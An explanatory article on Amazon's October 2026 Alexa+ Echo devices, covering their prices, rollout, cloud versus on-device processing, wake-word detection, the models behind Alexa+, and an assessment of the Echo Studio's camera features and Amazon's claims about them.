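# Amazon's October 2026 Alexa+ devices, including the Echo Studio with a camera

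## What did Amazon announce in October 2026?

On 28 October 2026 Amazon announced five home devices that work with Alexa+, the version of its voice assistant that runs on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Two are speakers from Echo, Amazon's line of speakers and screens that people control by talking to Alexa: a new Echo Dot, the small model, and an Echo Studio, the top model, which now comes in a version with a camera. The other three have screens. Echo Time is a bedside clock that can sense light sleep, the Alexa Photo Frame displays pictures from the owner's Amazon Photos account, and the Echo Show 16 is a 16-inch display with Amazon's Fire TV streaming software built in.

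Both speakers had a shipping date of 28 October, according to *Amazon unveils its newest lineup of Alexa devices* (Amazon, 2026), and *Amazon's Echo Time is a $200 camera-free smart clock* (Steele, 2026) gave the same date for the clock. The photo frame was to follow about a week later and the Echo Show 16 in the second half of December, according to *Amazon's new Echo Show 16 is a smart display and Fire TV* (Rao, 2026). Most of the screen and camera details in the table are from *Amazon puts a camera in Echo Studio so Alexa can see* (Popa, 2026), and the information about the Studio's chip is from *Amazon's new Echo Studio speaker is also a home surveillance camera* (Kerns, 2026).

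| Device | US launch price | Shipping | Screen | Camera | Chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Echo Dot | $99.99 (Kids version $109.99) | 28 October 2026 | none | none | AZ3 |
| Echo Studio with Home Camera | $249.99 | 28 October 2026 | none | built in | AZ3 Pro |
| Echo Time | $199.99 | 28 October 2026 | 3.2-inch round touchscreen | none | not confirmed |
| Alexa Photo Frame | $199.99 in black, about $230 in walnut or birch | early November 2026 (Amazon's estimate) | 10.1-inch touchscreen | none listed | not confirmed |
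| Echo Show 16 | $499.99, or $569.99 with an anti-glare screen | second half of December 2026 (planned) | 16-inch full HD | 13 megapixels, wide-angle, with night vision | not confirmed |

AZ3 and AZ3 Pro are processors that Amazon designs for its Echo devices. Amazon still sells the Echo Studio without a camera for $219.99. Kerns lists no other difference between the two versions, so the camera adds $30 to the price.

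As of 5 December 2026, the Echo Show 16 is available only for preorder, at $100 off. It has not started shipping, so there are no buyers' accounts to compare with Amazon's description. It is also available only in the US for now. Wilmot (2026) reported in *Amazon has gone big with its new Echo Show 16* that the British launch was still pending.

The count of five is Amazon's own. TechRadar's *8 new Echo and Alexa gadgets that Amazon just announced* reached eight by counting "product announcements", including some from the wider Amazon ecosystem. Among that day's other announcements, Popa mentions two Kids versions of the Echo Dot, Steele a children's version of the clock, and Rao Alexa Home Map, software that draws a 3D map of a home with its connected devices in place. The higher count probably comes from listing a few of these separately, not from any disagreement about the hardware.

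Amazon seems to have spread its launches over October 2026 instead of holding a launch event in New York. TWiT.tv's *A Breakdown of Amazon’s Latest Alexa Devices for the Smart Home* (2026) describes this as a break with the company's habit of one huge autumn show. TWiT, a podcast network, labels that text as AI-generated and human-reviewed, so it would be thin evidence on its own, but the dates of Amazon's other announcements support it. Amazon vice president Keith presented six new devices on 1 October in *Amazon introduces a completely redesigned Kindle family* (2026) and three tablets a week later in *Introducing all-new Amazon Alexa Tablets* (2026). Holt's *Everything Amazon announced in October 2026* (2026), a running list for the technology site Engadget, also noted new Amazon products every week. Amazon did hold a press event in Japan on 28 October, where it introduced Alexa+ to the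 country together with Echo Time and the new Echo Dot, according to a Japanese news site's *生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！* (2026).

### The four devices of 2025

The new hardware builds on four devices that Amazon presented on 30 September 2025. That launch did include an in-person event, where Engadget tried out the displays (*Amazon Echo Show 8 and Show 11 hands-on*). CE Pro's *Amazon Introduces Alexa+ Alongside New Echo, Fire TV, and Ring Devices* (2025) lists two speakers, the Echo Dot Max at $99.99 and a redesigned Echo Studio at $219.99, and two displays, the Echo Show 8 at $179.99 and the Echo Show 11 at $219.99. Amazon scheduled the speakers for release on 29 October 2025 and the displays for 12 November.

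According to Neowin's *Amazon unveils next-gen AI-powered Echo devices built for Alexa+*, these four introduced the AZ3 chips, with the AZ3 in the Dot Max and the AZ3 Pro in the rest. They also introduced Omnisense, Amazon's name for a combination of sensors, including sound, vision, ultrasound and Wi-Fi signals, that lets Alexa react to events in a room, such as a particular person walking in. The Echo Studio with Home Camera is the 2025 Studio with a camera added. The new Echo Dot is a more substantial revision and costs the same as the Dot Max did a year earlier.

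### From Alexa to Alexa+

An Echo contains microphones, a loudspeaker and a network connection. It listens for the wake word, usually "Alexa", and treats what follows as a request. Most requests are for everyday things. In a press release of 27 May for the Indian launch of two Echo speakers, Amazon (2026) listed music, household appliances, timers, alarms, the weather and shopping lists.

For such a request, the older Alexa first used speech recognition software to turn the sound into text. A second program then picked the most likely match from a long list of things Alexa could do, which engineers call "intents". An intent had blanks to fill, called "slots". For the request "set a timer for ten minutes", the program would choose the timer intent, put "ten minutes" in the duration slot, and start the timer. The spoken reply usually came from a template. Outside companies could extend the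 list by writing "skills", for which they supplied their own intents and sample phrases people might use.

This worked well for short, common commands, and it was fast and predictable. But a sentence that matched no intent on the list failed, even if a person would have understood it easily, and owners gradually learned which wordings worked. Requests that combined several tasks or depended on something from a minute earlier were even harder to handle.

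Developers train a large language model on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it handle phrasings that nobody wrote down in advance. In Alexa+, such models interpret the request, choose which services to call and compose the answer. CE Pro reported that the models run on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models on its own servers, and that an "expert" architecture links them to tens of thousands of devices and services. An expert is a bundle of instructions and software connections for one kind of task, such as controlling the lights. Amazon says Alexa+ can, for example, book a household repair through Thumbtack, an online marketplace for tradespeople, without anyone supervising the steps.

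The Japanese press event showed more clearly how Alexa+ differs in use from the older Alexa. Maruyama, who runs Amazon's Echo business in Japan, asked for sights in Shizuoka, then for free weekends in July, and Alexa+ offered two and asked which one to plan for. She then asked what she would need for a mountain hike, had it suggest rainwear, told it to put the second item in her shopping basket, and asked for a table for four at her favourite restaurant. The older Alexa could do several of these things separately, given the right words. But to follow these requests, the software had to use its earlier list to identify "the second item" and have stored which restaurant was her favourite. Because this was Amazon's own demonstration, it doesn't show how often such a chain of requests succeeds in people's homes.

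Hüber's *Alexa+ im Browser* describes how the website Alexa.com gives access to the same assistant as an Echo or a phone, with stored context of this kind shared across devices.

A new Echo and Alexa+ can each be used without the other. Hively (2026) explains in *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about* that Alexa+ runs on Echo Show and Echo Dot devices, on tablets, in a phone app and on the web. In India, Amazon launched the Echo Dot Max and the Echo Studio in May 2026 with the ordinary Alexa, and Alexa+ arrived only in September. Popa notes that some features of the October devices require Alexa+, which matters most to buyers in places where Amazon has not yet introduced it.

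### Dates and countries

Amazon announced Alexa+ in February 2025 and opened an "early access" programme that spring. Vice's *Echo, Echo, Echo... You Hear That?* (2025) found the rollout blander than many had hoped. The programme was still running in September 2025. Owners of Echo Show displays had priority, but anyone who bought one of the four new devices got access immediately. Amazon made Alexa+ generally available in the United States sometime in the following year. By 20 October 2026, Hively reported, all members of Prime, Amazon's paid membership, could use Alexa+ at no extra charge. Everyone else pays a monthly fee for the full service.

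Alexa+ also began in early access in Canada, in autumn 2025. On 11 June 2026, Quintet (2026) reported in *Amazon Just Opened Alexa+ to All Canadians. Here’s What’s Changed* that Amazon had dropped the restriction. The assistant was available in Britain by July 2026, when Wilmot (2026) reported in *Alexa.com is officially live in the UK* that the browser version had opened. It has also reached Australia, according to TechRadar's *G’day, Alexa+*.

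Elsewhere Alexa+ is newer and less settled:

- **Brazil:** Santiago (2026), in *Alexa+*, reported in June 2026 that people could sign up for early access.
- **India:** early access started in mid-September 2026, according to GadgetBond's *Amazon launches Alexa+ in India* (2026).
- **Japan:** early access began on 29 October 2026, the day after the device announcement. It is free for now, and ケータイ Watch's *アマゾン「Alexa+」、提供開始 月額3000円でプライム会員は無料* (2026) reported that Prime members will pay nothing extra after the full release either.
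- **Germany and Italy:** both were still in early access on 10 November 2026, when Alexa.com opened to participants. Hüber reported this for Germany and Williams (2026), in *Alexa+ arrives on the web*, for Italy.

That makes at least nine countries, if Brazil's sign-up counts. The devices are released on a separate schedule, so a country can have the assistant but lack some devices. Britain, for example, has to wait for the Echo Show 16.

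### How many people use it

Amazon opened its October announcement by saying that hundreds of millions of customers are using "the new Alexa experiences", and that they talk to Alexa two to three times more and ask for more complex things.

Amazon left almost every term undefined when it made that claim. "The new Alexa experiences" may mean Alexa+ alone or include other recent changes to Alexa. A customer could be a person, an account or a household, and could use the assistant daily or have tried it only once. Amazon also did not state a baseline for the multiple. It might be comparing the same people before and after they switched, or people who have the new assistant with people who do not. The second comparison would overstate the effect of Alexa+ if keen users switched first.

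How much more people are "talking" to Alexa+ depends on what Amazon counts. An assistant that holds a conversation produces more exchanges for the same task. In the Japanese demonstration, for example, Alexa+ answered a question about free weekends with another question, which invites an extra reply from the user. If Amazon counts each utterance, some of the increase comes from the assistant's design and would appear even if people got no more done. Minutes of use would have a similar problem. Completed tasks per household would be a better measure, but the announcement doesn't include that number.

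Amazon gave more exact figures for Japan. Maruyama told the press event that customers there had interacted with Alexa nearly 30 billion times over three years, and that Alexa had carried out more than 2.6 billion smart home actions in the past year. These figures are for the older assistant, because Alexa+ had not yet started in Japan.

The claim looks somewhat stronger when compared with Amazon's earlier one. PPC Land's *Amazon announces four new Echo devices with custom silicon for Alexa* (2025) reported that in September 2025 Amazon said millions of people in early access talked to Alexa+ more than twice as much. Early-access users tend to be enthusiasts, so one would expect the multiple to fall once ordinary owners joined them. Amazon now reports a similar or higher multiple for a far larger group. It has not shown that it measured both figures in the same way, but if it did, the enthusiasm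 of early users alone does not explain the increase in use.

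## Which parts of the AI run on the device and which in the cloud?

Almost everything people would recognise as Alexa+'s intelligence runs in Amazon's data centres. The chip in the speaker cleans up the sound, detects the wake word and helps determine whether someone is talking to the device. Amazon advertises "on-device AI" in the new Echo Dot, but uses the phrase for sharper conversation detection and less background noise, neither of which involves working out what a request means.

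The table follows one request, "Alexa, turn off the kitchen light", from the room to the reply.

| Step | Where it runs |
|---|---|
| Microphones pick up the sound | device |
| Software filters out noise | device |
| A small neural network detects "Alexa" | device, with a second check in the cloud |
| Software decides whether later speech is also meant for Alexa | partly on the device; Amazon has not disclosed the split |
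| The speaker uploads the recording | from device to cloud |
| Speech recognition turns sound into text | cloud |
| A language model interprets the request | cloud |
| Alexa+ calls the service that controls the light | cloud, though a radio in the speaker may send the last signal to the bulb |
| Alexa+ speaks its reply | the device plays it; Amazon has not disclosed where Alexa+ generates the voice |

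### Picking a voice out of the room

The Echo Studio with Home Camera has four microphones, according to Kerns, and TechRadar lists a fourth microphone among the upgrades to the new Echo Dot. Several microphones help isolate a voice because it reaches them at slightly different times. If two microphones are seven centimetres apart, a voice from the side reaches the nearer one about 0.2 milliseconds earlier. Software can shift one recording by that amount and add the two together, which strengthens the voice and weakens sounds from other directions.

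A speaker also has to remove its own music from the sound its microphones pick up. The software has a copy of what it is playing, so it can estimate how the music sounds at the microphones and subtract it. Noise from a television or a clattering pan is harder to remove because the software has no copy of it. For that noise, a neural network trained on many examples of speech and noise can estimate which parts of the sound belong to the voice.

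Amazon built the AI Accelerator for this kind of work. Nearly all the computation in a neural network is multiplying and adding numbers, and an accelerator does many of these operations at once. An ordinary processor could do them too, but it would be slower and use more power, which matters for software that runs all day. Amazon's launch announcements don't give the accelerator's speed or memory.

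### Detecting the wake word

Wake-word detection has to run on the device, both for privacy and to limit how much data the speaker uploads. Uncompressed speech recorded at 16,000 samples a second, with two bytes per sample, takes up 32 kilobytes a second. At that rate, a five-second request is 160 kilobytes, but a speaker that uploaded audio continuously would send about 2.8 gigabytes a day.

Amazon's researchers published the general method for detecting a wake word on the device in *Monophone-Based Background Modeling for Two-Stage On-Device Wake Word Detection* (Wu, Panchapagesan and colleagues, 2018). A neural network estimates which speech sound each short slice of audio contains. A second piece of software checks whether the sequence of estimates fits the wake word better than it fits other speech or noise. If it does, another small classifier accepts or rejects the whole candidate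 word. A neural network of this kind with 500,000 parameters, the numbers it learns in training, needs only half a megabyte at one byte per parameter.

If the detector's threshold is too strict, people have to repeat themselves, and if it is too loose, the speaker wakes up during a film. A detector that makes 100 decisions a second makes 8.6 million a day, so even one false alarm per million decisions would wake the speaker eight or nine times daily. Amazon therefore runs a second, larger check on its servers after the speaker starts uploading audio, which can stop a request that began by mistake.

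An Echo first checks for the wake word on the device itself. SlashGear's *Can Amazon Alexa Devices Work Without Wi-Fi?* describes an Echo without an internet connection responding to a question by apologizing that it cannot reach the internet. To respond at all, it must have detected the wake word locally.

### The claim of "over 50%"

Amazon claimed in September 2025 that the AZ3 in the Echo Dot Max improved Alexa's wake word detection "by over 50%". The claim doesn't specify the older device used for comparison, the kind of room, the noise level or the number of speakers tested. The October 2026 description of the new Echo Dot omits the percentage.

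Amazon probably means that the new speaker misses the wake word less than half as often as the older device, not that it detects the word over 50% more often. Detections could rise that much only if the older device had missed over a third of wake words. If an older Echo missed ten out of 100 calls in a noisy kitchen, the new one would miss fewer than five. But if the older one missed only two in a quiet bedroom, the improvement would be about one extra detection per 100 calls, which few owners would notice.

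Amazon also left out the rate of accidental wake-ups. Loosening a detector's threshold reduces misses but causes more accidental wake-ups, so either figure without the other is weak evidence of the detector's quality. The gain may also not come from the chip alone, since Amazon credits its "best microphone array yet" in the same sentence.

In the Canadian and Australian versions of the statement, Amazon wrote "nearly 50%", which cannot describe the same measurement as a figure over 50%. Amazon may have tested different accents or devices, or an editor may have preferred more cautious wording. In *Amazon's AZ3 Chips Help Advance Voice-First AI Agentic UX*, an analyst's note for the consultancy Futurum, Blanchard (2025) restated the claim as a gain in accuracy "compared to older Echo models". Amazon's sentence doesn't include that baseline, and Blanchard didn't base it on measurements of his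 own.

### Who is talking to whom?

If the person who turned off the kitchen light then says "and the one in the hall" without the wake word, software has to decide whether they were talking to Alexa or to someone else in the room. Amazon calls this "conversation detection" and lists it first among the AZ3's improvements.

Mallidi, Maas and colleagues at Amazon (2018) studied how to detect whether speech is meant for a device in *Device-directed Utterance Detection*. They trained one network on the sound of the speech and another on the speech recogniser's transcript. They also used data from inside the recogniser, including its confidence scores for the transcript. People often speak more clearly and in shorter commands to a device than to each other, and confidence scores tend to be lower for mumbled speech from across the room.

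The equal error rate is the error rate at the setting where the system wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects the same share of utterances. The reported rate was 10.9% with sound alone, 20.1% with words alone, 9.3% with the evidence from the recogniser and 5.2% with all three together.

These results are from long before the AZ3, but they suggest why the work might be split between the device and the cloud. A chip in the speaker can analyze the sound immediately, but the other evidence exists only after speech recognition, which for Alexa+ happens in the cloud. A sensible design would let the device make a quick first estimate and the servers correct it. Amazon has not said that the AZ3 works this way, nor has it published an error rate for it.

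### What happens after the upload

Amazon once seemed to be moving speech recognition from the cloud to the speaker. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon builds custom AZ1 ‘neural edge’ processor into its new Echo speaker* (2020) described a chip that could process speech locally and might in theory let an Echo work with a poor connection or none. Some owners could later choose a setting called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", which kept the audio of most commands on the device. The exceptions, according to an explanation from Amazon quoted in *Alexa Removing “Do Not Send Voice Recordings” Feature*, included calls, messages, announcements and the recordings that taught Alexa to recognise a particular voice.

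On 28 March 2025, Amazon withdrew the local voice processing setting. Jackson (2025), in *Do You Hear What I Hear?*, reported that the company had emailed the people who used it, and ChannelNews' *Amazon Discontinues Local Voice Processing for Echo Devices* listed the affected models as the fourth-generation Echo Dot, the Echo Show 10 and the Echo Show 15. Amazon said its generative AI features needed the cloud's processing power. Echo chips have become more powerful since 2020, but owners can now keep less speech recognition on the device.

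Once the request has been converted to text, a routing system chooses a language model for it, which Amazon describes as a way to balance accuracy against speed. A command to turn off a light needs a quick answer and little reasoning, so a small, fast model is enough. Planning a holiday around a family calendar may justify a slower one. To turn off the kitchen light, the chosen model calls on the "expert" for lighting, which sends the command. If the bulb connects directly to the speaker's smart home hub, the command goes from the speaker to the cloud and back, and the speaker's radio then switches off the light.

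### Which models are behind Alexa+?

Amazon has named two families of models used in Alexa+: Nova, which it makes itself, and Claude, which is made by Anthropic, an AI company in which Amazon is a large investor. Anthropic confirmed in 2025 that Alexa+ reaches Claude through Amazon Bedrock, so Claude runs in the cloud. Alexa+ may also use other models, as *Amazon's Next-Gen Voice Assistant*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, mentions "other large language models" without naming them.

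The division of work between Claude and Nova was disputed from the start. Just after Amazon presented Alexa+ in February 2025, CNBC cited unnamed sources who said Claude was doing the harder work. In NBC Miami's version of the story, Claude had handled the more complex tasks Amazon showed at its launch event. Amazon called the report false. According to PYMNTS's *Amazon Denies Anthropic AI Is Powering Advanced Alexa Capabilities*, a spokesperson said Nova had handled over 70% of conversations in the previous four weeks, including complex requests.

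The two accounts could both be true. Simple requests are far more common than difficult ones, so Nova could handle 70% of all conversations while Claude handled most of the difficult ones. The spokesperson said Nova's share was "including complex requests" but not how many. Most of those four weeks fell before the launch, so the 70% figure must come largely from testing and may differ now that ordinary households use Alexa+.

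The most recent disclosure is an undated page from AWS, Amazon's cloud computing division, which still gives the Nova and Claude models as examples. The page must be later than September 2025, when Amazon still listed Bose and Sonos as future partners, because it describes Alexa+ as already built into their products. Amazon's descriptions don't include version numbers or the share of requests each model currently handles. Because the router runs in the cloud, Amazon can replace a model overnight without changing the speaker, so an Echo bought in October may already be using a different one.

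### Why a large model does not fit in a speaker

A language model consists mostly of its parameters, and the device that runs it has to keep them in memory. The memory needed is roughly the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. Amazon and Anthropic do not publish the sizes of Nova and Claude, but a model with 100 billion parameters, for example, would need 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Engineers can round each parameter to fit in half a byte, usually with some loss of quality, but the model would still need 50 gigabytes.

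Amazon doesn't advertise how much memory its speakers have, but two gigabytes would be a generous guess for a $100 device. At half a byte per parameter, a model with four billion parameters would fill all of that, leaving no room for the operating system, the music player or the conversation.

Speed is an equally serious obstacle. A model generates its answer one token at a time, each about as long as a short word, and in the simplest design it has to read all of its parameters from memory for each token. A common type of low-power memory chip can deliver about 13 gigabytes a second. At that rate, reading 50 gigabytes would take nearly four seconds, so a 20-token reply would take more than a minute. Some newer models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which shortens the reading time, but all of the parameters still have to fit in memory.

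Much smaller models fit. One with a billion parameters needs about half a gigabyte once the parameters are rounded, and the same memory chip could read it about 25 times a second. It could plausibly interpret "turn off the kitchen light", though it would contain far less information about the world than the models in Amazon's data centres.

### What the AZ3 Pro can run and what it does run

The AZ3 Pro may be able to run small models locally. Amazon said in 2025 that the chip does everything the AZ3 does with audio and adds support for "state-of-the-art language models and vision transformers".

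A vision transformer is an image model with the same basic design as a language model, as SiliconANGLE's *Amazon debuts new Echo devices, Kindle Scribe e-readers and Alexa+ features* (2025) briefly explains. It cuts a picture into small squares, often 16 pixels wide, and encodes each square and its position as a list of numbers. The model then compares every square with every other, so that a handle next to a cylinder can count as evidence for a mug. It may produce a label such as "mug", or a numerical summary that a language model can use to answer a question about the picture.

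An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 squares and about 38,000 comparisons in each round. A 13-megapixel photograph would give about 51,000 squares and 2.6 billion comparisons, so software normally shrinks the picture first. A widely used early version of the model has 86 million parameters, or 86 megabytes at one byte each, so it could easily fit in a speaker's memory.

But "support" describes what a chip can do, and Amazon's 2025 statement does not name any language model or vision transformer that runs on an Echo. It describes the accelerator as built for "AI edge models of the future". Blanchard makes a much stronger claim, that the Pro lets Alexa+ interpret speech and images directly on the device. His note offers no test of this, and Futurum discloses that it works for many technology companies. Tolomia (2026), in *Amazon is designing its own AI chips for Echo and Fire TV*, writes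 that the chips process AI workloads locally. This is closer to what Amazon has established, and it would be true even if the only such workload were wake-word detection.

The camera appears to rely on the cloud, based on what Amazon has disclosed. Popa reports that an indicator on the device shows when the camera sends images or video to the cloud. Hüber notes in *Echo Studio mit Home-Kamera und Echo Dot im Test* that recognising objects in front of the camera requires Alexa+, so visual questions depend on the same cloud assistant as spoken ones. A small local model might, for example, check whether anyone is holding something up before the speaker uploads a picture, but Amazon has not announced that the AZ3 Pro does this.

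### Omnisense, sensor by sensor

Omnisense is a name for a changing set of sensors. In 2025 Amazon listed six: camera, audio, ultrasound, Wi-Fi radar, accelerometer and Wi-Fi CSI. Most help detect whether someone is there, so that Alexa can start a "routine", a series of actions the owner has set up.

The camera on the 2025 Echo Show models lets Alexa recognise a particular person who walks up to the screen. The microphones can pick up other sounds as well as speech.

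Ultrasonic motion sensing works like sonar. The speaker plays a tone too high for people to hear, and the microphones record its reflections. A wall reflects the tone at the same pitch, but a moving person changes it. Someone walking towards the speaker at one metre a second raises a 30,000-hertz tone by about 175 hertz. Amazon's *The science behind ultrasonic motion sensing for Echo* describes the difficulty of doing this with hardware designed for music, often while music is playing. It also describes the need to limit false alarms when detecting rare events. A room may be empty for most of the day, so a detector that is only occasionally wrong could still turn on the lights several times a night when nobody is there.

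Wi-Fi channel state information (CSI) records how a radio signal changed on its way from the router to the device, measured separately at many frequencies. A person who crosses the room alters the signal's paths, and software can detect the change. Amazon does not explain the term "Wi-Fi radar", but it presumably means that the device sends out its own radio signal and analyses the reflections. Both methods can sense movement in the dark without producing a picture.

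The accelerometer measures the device's movement. In the 2022 Echo Dot, according to Amazon, it let owners tap the top to pause music or dismiss a timer. That model could also start a fan when the room reached a certain temperature. The six-part list of 2025 omits temperature, but Amazon (2026) described Omnisense on the Echo Studio and Echo Dot Max in India as "presence, motion, and temperature detection". Much of Omnisense therefore predates its name. Tom's Guide's *Amazon Echos can now detect if you’re in the room* reported ultrasonic presence detection on fourth-generation Echo speakers.

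Of the October 2026 devices, the evidence for Omnisense is strongest for the Echo Studio with Home Camera. It has the same hardware as the 2025 Studio, which Dell's online shop lists as having Omnisense, plus a camera. The new Echo Dot measures room temperature, but Amazon's launch announcement does not use the name Omnisense for it. Echo Time uses ultrasound to sense a sleeper's breathing, and the Echo Show 16 has a camera, but it is unconfirmed whether Amazon counts either of them, or the photo frame, as an Omnisense device.

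Blanchard writes that the chips process the sensor data locally instead of sending it raw to the cloud. That would be a sensible design, since a routine needs only the conclusion that someone has entered the room. In its own statement, Amazon describes Omnisense as "built on top of" the chips but doesn't specify which data leave the device.

### Without an internet connection

According to SlashGear, alarms and timers set before a speaker loses its internet connection still ring, but a voice command won't stop them, so someone has to press the button on the speaker. Bluetooth also works. BGR's *Can You Use An Amazon Echo Dot Without Internet?* adds that the phone must have been paired with the Echo Dot beforehand, and that the Dot cannot set a new alarm or control smart home devices while offline.

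Echo models with a smart home hub used to work better without the internet. *Local Voice Control*, a discussion on the forum of the smart home software Home Assistant, quotes an archived Amazon page listing what their owners could still do by voice: switch lights and plugs connected directly to the Echo, ask for the time or date, change the volume, and stop alarms and timers. Most older Echo Dots had no hub, which probably explains the disagreement with SlashGear about stopping an alarm by voice.

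The new Echo Dot and Echo Studio both have the radio needed to control a light locally. They would also need software that recognises a few commands without the cloud, which a chip from 2020 could run. Amazon has not confirmed that the old list applies to either speaker when it runs Alexa+. Conversation, visual questions and bookings would stop without an internet connection in any case, because the models that handle them run in the data centre.

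## What can Alexa do with a camera in the Echo Studio?

The Echo Studio with Home Camera has a 13-megapixel camera on the front. According to Kerns, it otherwise matches the 2025 model, with the same 3.5-inch woofer, four microphones and AZ3 Pro chip. For the extra $30, or €20 in Germany, owners can ask Alexa+ about something they hold up to the camera, or look into the room from the Alexa app. Amazon has also promised video calls that use the speaker's camera and a Fire TV's screen.

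Echo displays already had cameras. TechRadar's *Amazon just unveiled 4 new AI-powered, Echo speakers* mentions a 13-megapixel one in the two Echo Show models of 2025. The larger model launched at $219.99, $30 less than the Studio with a camera, and has a screen. The Studio therefore makes sense mainly for people who want a better speaker and would also use a camera.

### From a game box to spoken rules

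In Amazon's main example, someone holds up a board game box and Alexa explains the rules. Amazon has not published a technical description of this feature, but systems that answer questions about pictures generally follow the same steps.

Suppose the game is Ticket to Ride, in which players build railway lines on a map, and the person asks, "Alexa, how do you play this?" The Echo Studio uploads the question as usual, but it doesn't name the game. A language model has to infer that "this" probably means something in front of the camera, and then request a picture.

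The speaker sends one or more images to Amazon's servers. Software there shrinks each image or crops it to the box. An image model then encodes the result, and the language model processes it together with the question. The large letters and artwork on the lid are usually enough to identify a well-known game.

The picture gives Alexa+ only the name of the game, because the rules are in a booklet inside the box. Alexa+ could get the rules from what its language model learned in training or from a web search. The headline of Hüber's test describes Alexa+ as looking for game instructions, which hints at a search. Someone who can read the name could say it aloud and get the same explanation from an Echo Studio without a camera.

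Alexa+ then has to explain the rules without a screen. Reading a 3,000-word rulebook aloud would take 20 minutes at a normal speaking pace, so to be useful, Alexa+ has to give a short summary and then answer questions that come up during play. Those questions may be the best reason to use a speaker, since players can ask them without putting down their cards. Only questions about the position on the board need a camera.

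### Where the answer can go wrong

Small print is hard for the camera to read because a wide view leaves few pixels for each letter. A 13-megapixel picture is typically about 4,200 pixels wide. Amazon's launch announcement doesn't give the camera's angle of view, but if it is 90 degrees, a camera 60 centimetres from a box would capture an area 1.2 metres wide at about 3.5 pixels per millimetre. Title letters two centimetres high would be about 70 pixels tall and easy to read. Small print 1.5 millimetres high would be about five pixels tall, which is hard to read even in a sharp picture.

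Shrinking the picture makes this worse. At 1,000 pixels wide, the title would still be about 17 pixels tall, but the small print would be little more than one. At 224 pixels, the size in the earlier vision transformer example, even the title would be unreadable. Software can avoid much of this loss by finding the box first and enlarging that part of the original picture. The owner can also hold the box closer, if the camera can still focus on it.

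More pixels cannot restore detail lost to glare. Many game boxes are glossy, and the reflection of a ceiling lamp can leave a white patch over part of the title. The model may still identify the game from the remaining letters and the artwork. Tilting the box usually moves the reflection, and if the camera took several pictures in quick succession, the software might be able to pick one without it.

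Mistaking the edition is probably harder to notice than either. *Ticket to Ride: Europe* looks much like the original game, but it adds tunnels, ferries and train stations. If the model misses the word "Europe", Alexa+ may explain the original game correctly but leave out rules that the players need. Most of the explanation would match the contents of the box, so they might not suspect a mistake until they noticed the plastic stations.

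All of these errors are harder to correct without a screen. People using a phone can see that a lid is half out of the picture or too bright, but Studio owners have to judge from the answer. Alexa+ could help by naming the game and edition before explaining anything, so that the owner can correct a mistake.

A demonstration in which Alexa+ recognises a game's box is weak evidence that it explains the game well, because it can still get the edition or the rules wrong. Suppose, hypothetically, that it identified the game 95% of the time, got the edition right in 90% of those cases, and got the rules right in 90% of the cases where it had the right edition. About 77% of its answers would then be fully correct.

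### What independent tests have established

There is no independent evidence of how often visual questions succeed. Amazon has not published a success rate, and the launch-day articles by Kerns and Popa base their descriptions of the camera on Amazon's account.

Hüber's hands-on test of the camera with Alexa+ in everyday use appeared on 29 November 2026. Such a test can show whether the feature works with particular objects, but estimating its reliability would take many more attempts. If a reviewer held up 20 boxes and Alexa+ identified them all correctly, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence.

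A more informative test would use several editions of the same games, at different distances and under different lamps, and would score the name, edition and rules separately. It should also include a few objects that nobody could identify from a picture, because an assistant that says it can't identify an object is more useful than one that makes up an answer.

### Are the advertised uses contrived?

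Kerns argues that Amazon "doesn't make a strong case" for using the camera with Alexa+. The board game example supports his view, since telling Alexa the name of the game would work as well as the picture.

In Amazon's other example, Alexa+ recognises a box of cereal and helps the owner reorder it. Kerns describes a variation in which it helps someone shop for other flavours. A picture can be useful here because people may not want to recite the brand, flavour and size. But the size is often in small print, and a model that misses it could put the wrong size in the basket.

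A barcode would identify the exact product if the camera could read it. The thinnest bars in a standard supermarket barcode are about a third of a millimetre wide. With the same 90-degree view as before, each would cover roughly one pixel at 60 centimetres, too little for reliable reading, and about two at 30 centimetres. The owner would also have to turn the packet round to find the code. Amazon's launch announcement mentions recognising the box but not reading barcodes.

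Amazon argues more broadly that the camera gives Alexa "context" and a "richer understanding of the room around it". This is more persuasive for things people can't easily name, such as an unlabelled charger, a plant with spots on its leaves, or a packet with instructions in a language they can't read. Describing these aloud would be slow and might leave out the detail that matters. They would have been better examples than a game with its name on the lid, though Alexa+ is equally untested on them.

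Amazon's examples are realistic for blind and partially sighted people. In 2019 Amazon introduced Show and Tell, an Echo Show feature that helps them identify packaged food. The user holds up a tin or a packet and asks Alexa what it is. Someone who cannot read the label gains little from the Echo Show's screen, so a speaker with a camera could suit them well, provided that Alexa+ gives spoken guidance about how to hold the object. Amazon's launch announcement doesn't mention such guidance.

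For most other people, the main alternative is a phone. It has a camera and a screen, is usually within reach, and can be carried to a plant or a fuse box, while the speaker stays on a shelf. Alexa+ is also available in a phone app. The speaker is more convenient when the phone is in another room or the owner has flour on their hands, but those occasions alone may be too rare to justify $30.

### The Echo Look

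Amazon has sold an Alexa camera without a screen before. The Echo Look, which it introduced in 2017 at $199.99 and at first sold by invitation, was a small upright camera for the bedroom or wardrobe. It took a full-length photo or short video of the owner's outfit on a spoken command, and the pictures appeared in an app on their phone. It had built-in lights and a depth sensor that let the software blur the background.

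The Look's Style Check feature compared two outfits and recommended one, using machine learning and advice from fashion specialists. Unlike the board game example, this needed a picture, because few people could describe an outfit well enough for a useful comparison. The Look could also photograph people from across the room while their hands were free, which is awkward with a phone.

Amazon still withdrew the Look, announcing in 2020 that the device and its app would stop working on 24 July of that year. It said it had moved the style features to its shopping app and other Alexa devices, where more customers could use them. Amazon did not publish sales figures, so it's unclear how much weak demand contributed. But its explanation means that the features no longer needed a dedicated camera.

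The Echo Studio is mainly a speaker, so it would still be useful for playing music if Amazon dropped visual questions, unlike the Look, which had little to offer once Amazon shut down its service. But Studio owners would lose part of what they had paid the extra $30 for.

### Looking into the room from a phone

The second use is live viewing, which is simpler and doesn't require Alexa+ to understand what is in the picture. When the owner opens the Alexa app away from home, the speaker turns on its streaming indicator and sends live video to the phone over the internet. The video could be enough to show whether a window is open or the dog is on the sofa.

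Amazon's launch announcement describes only checking on a room from the app, which is part of what people usually expect from "a home surveillance camera", as Kerns's headline calls the speaker. A live view helps only if the owner happens to look at the right moment. A typical security camera also detects movement, sends an alert and saves the video, so the owner can find out later what happened.

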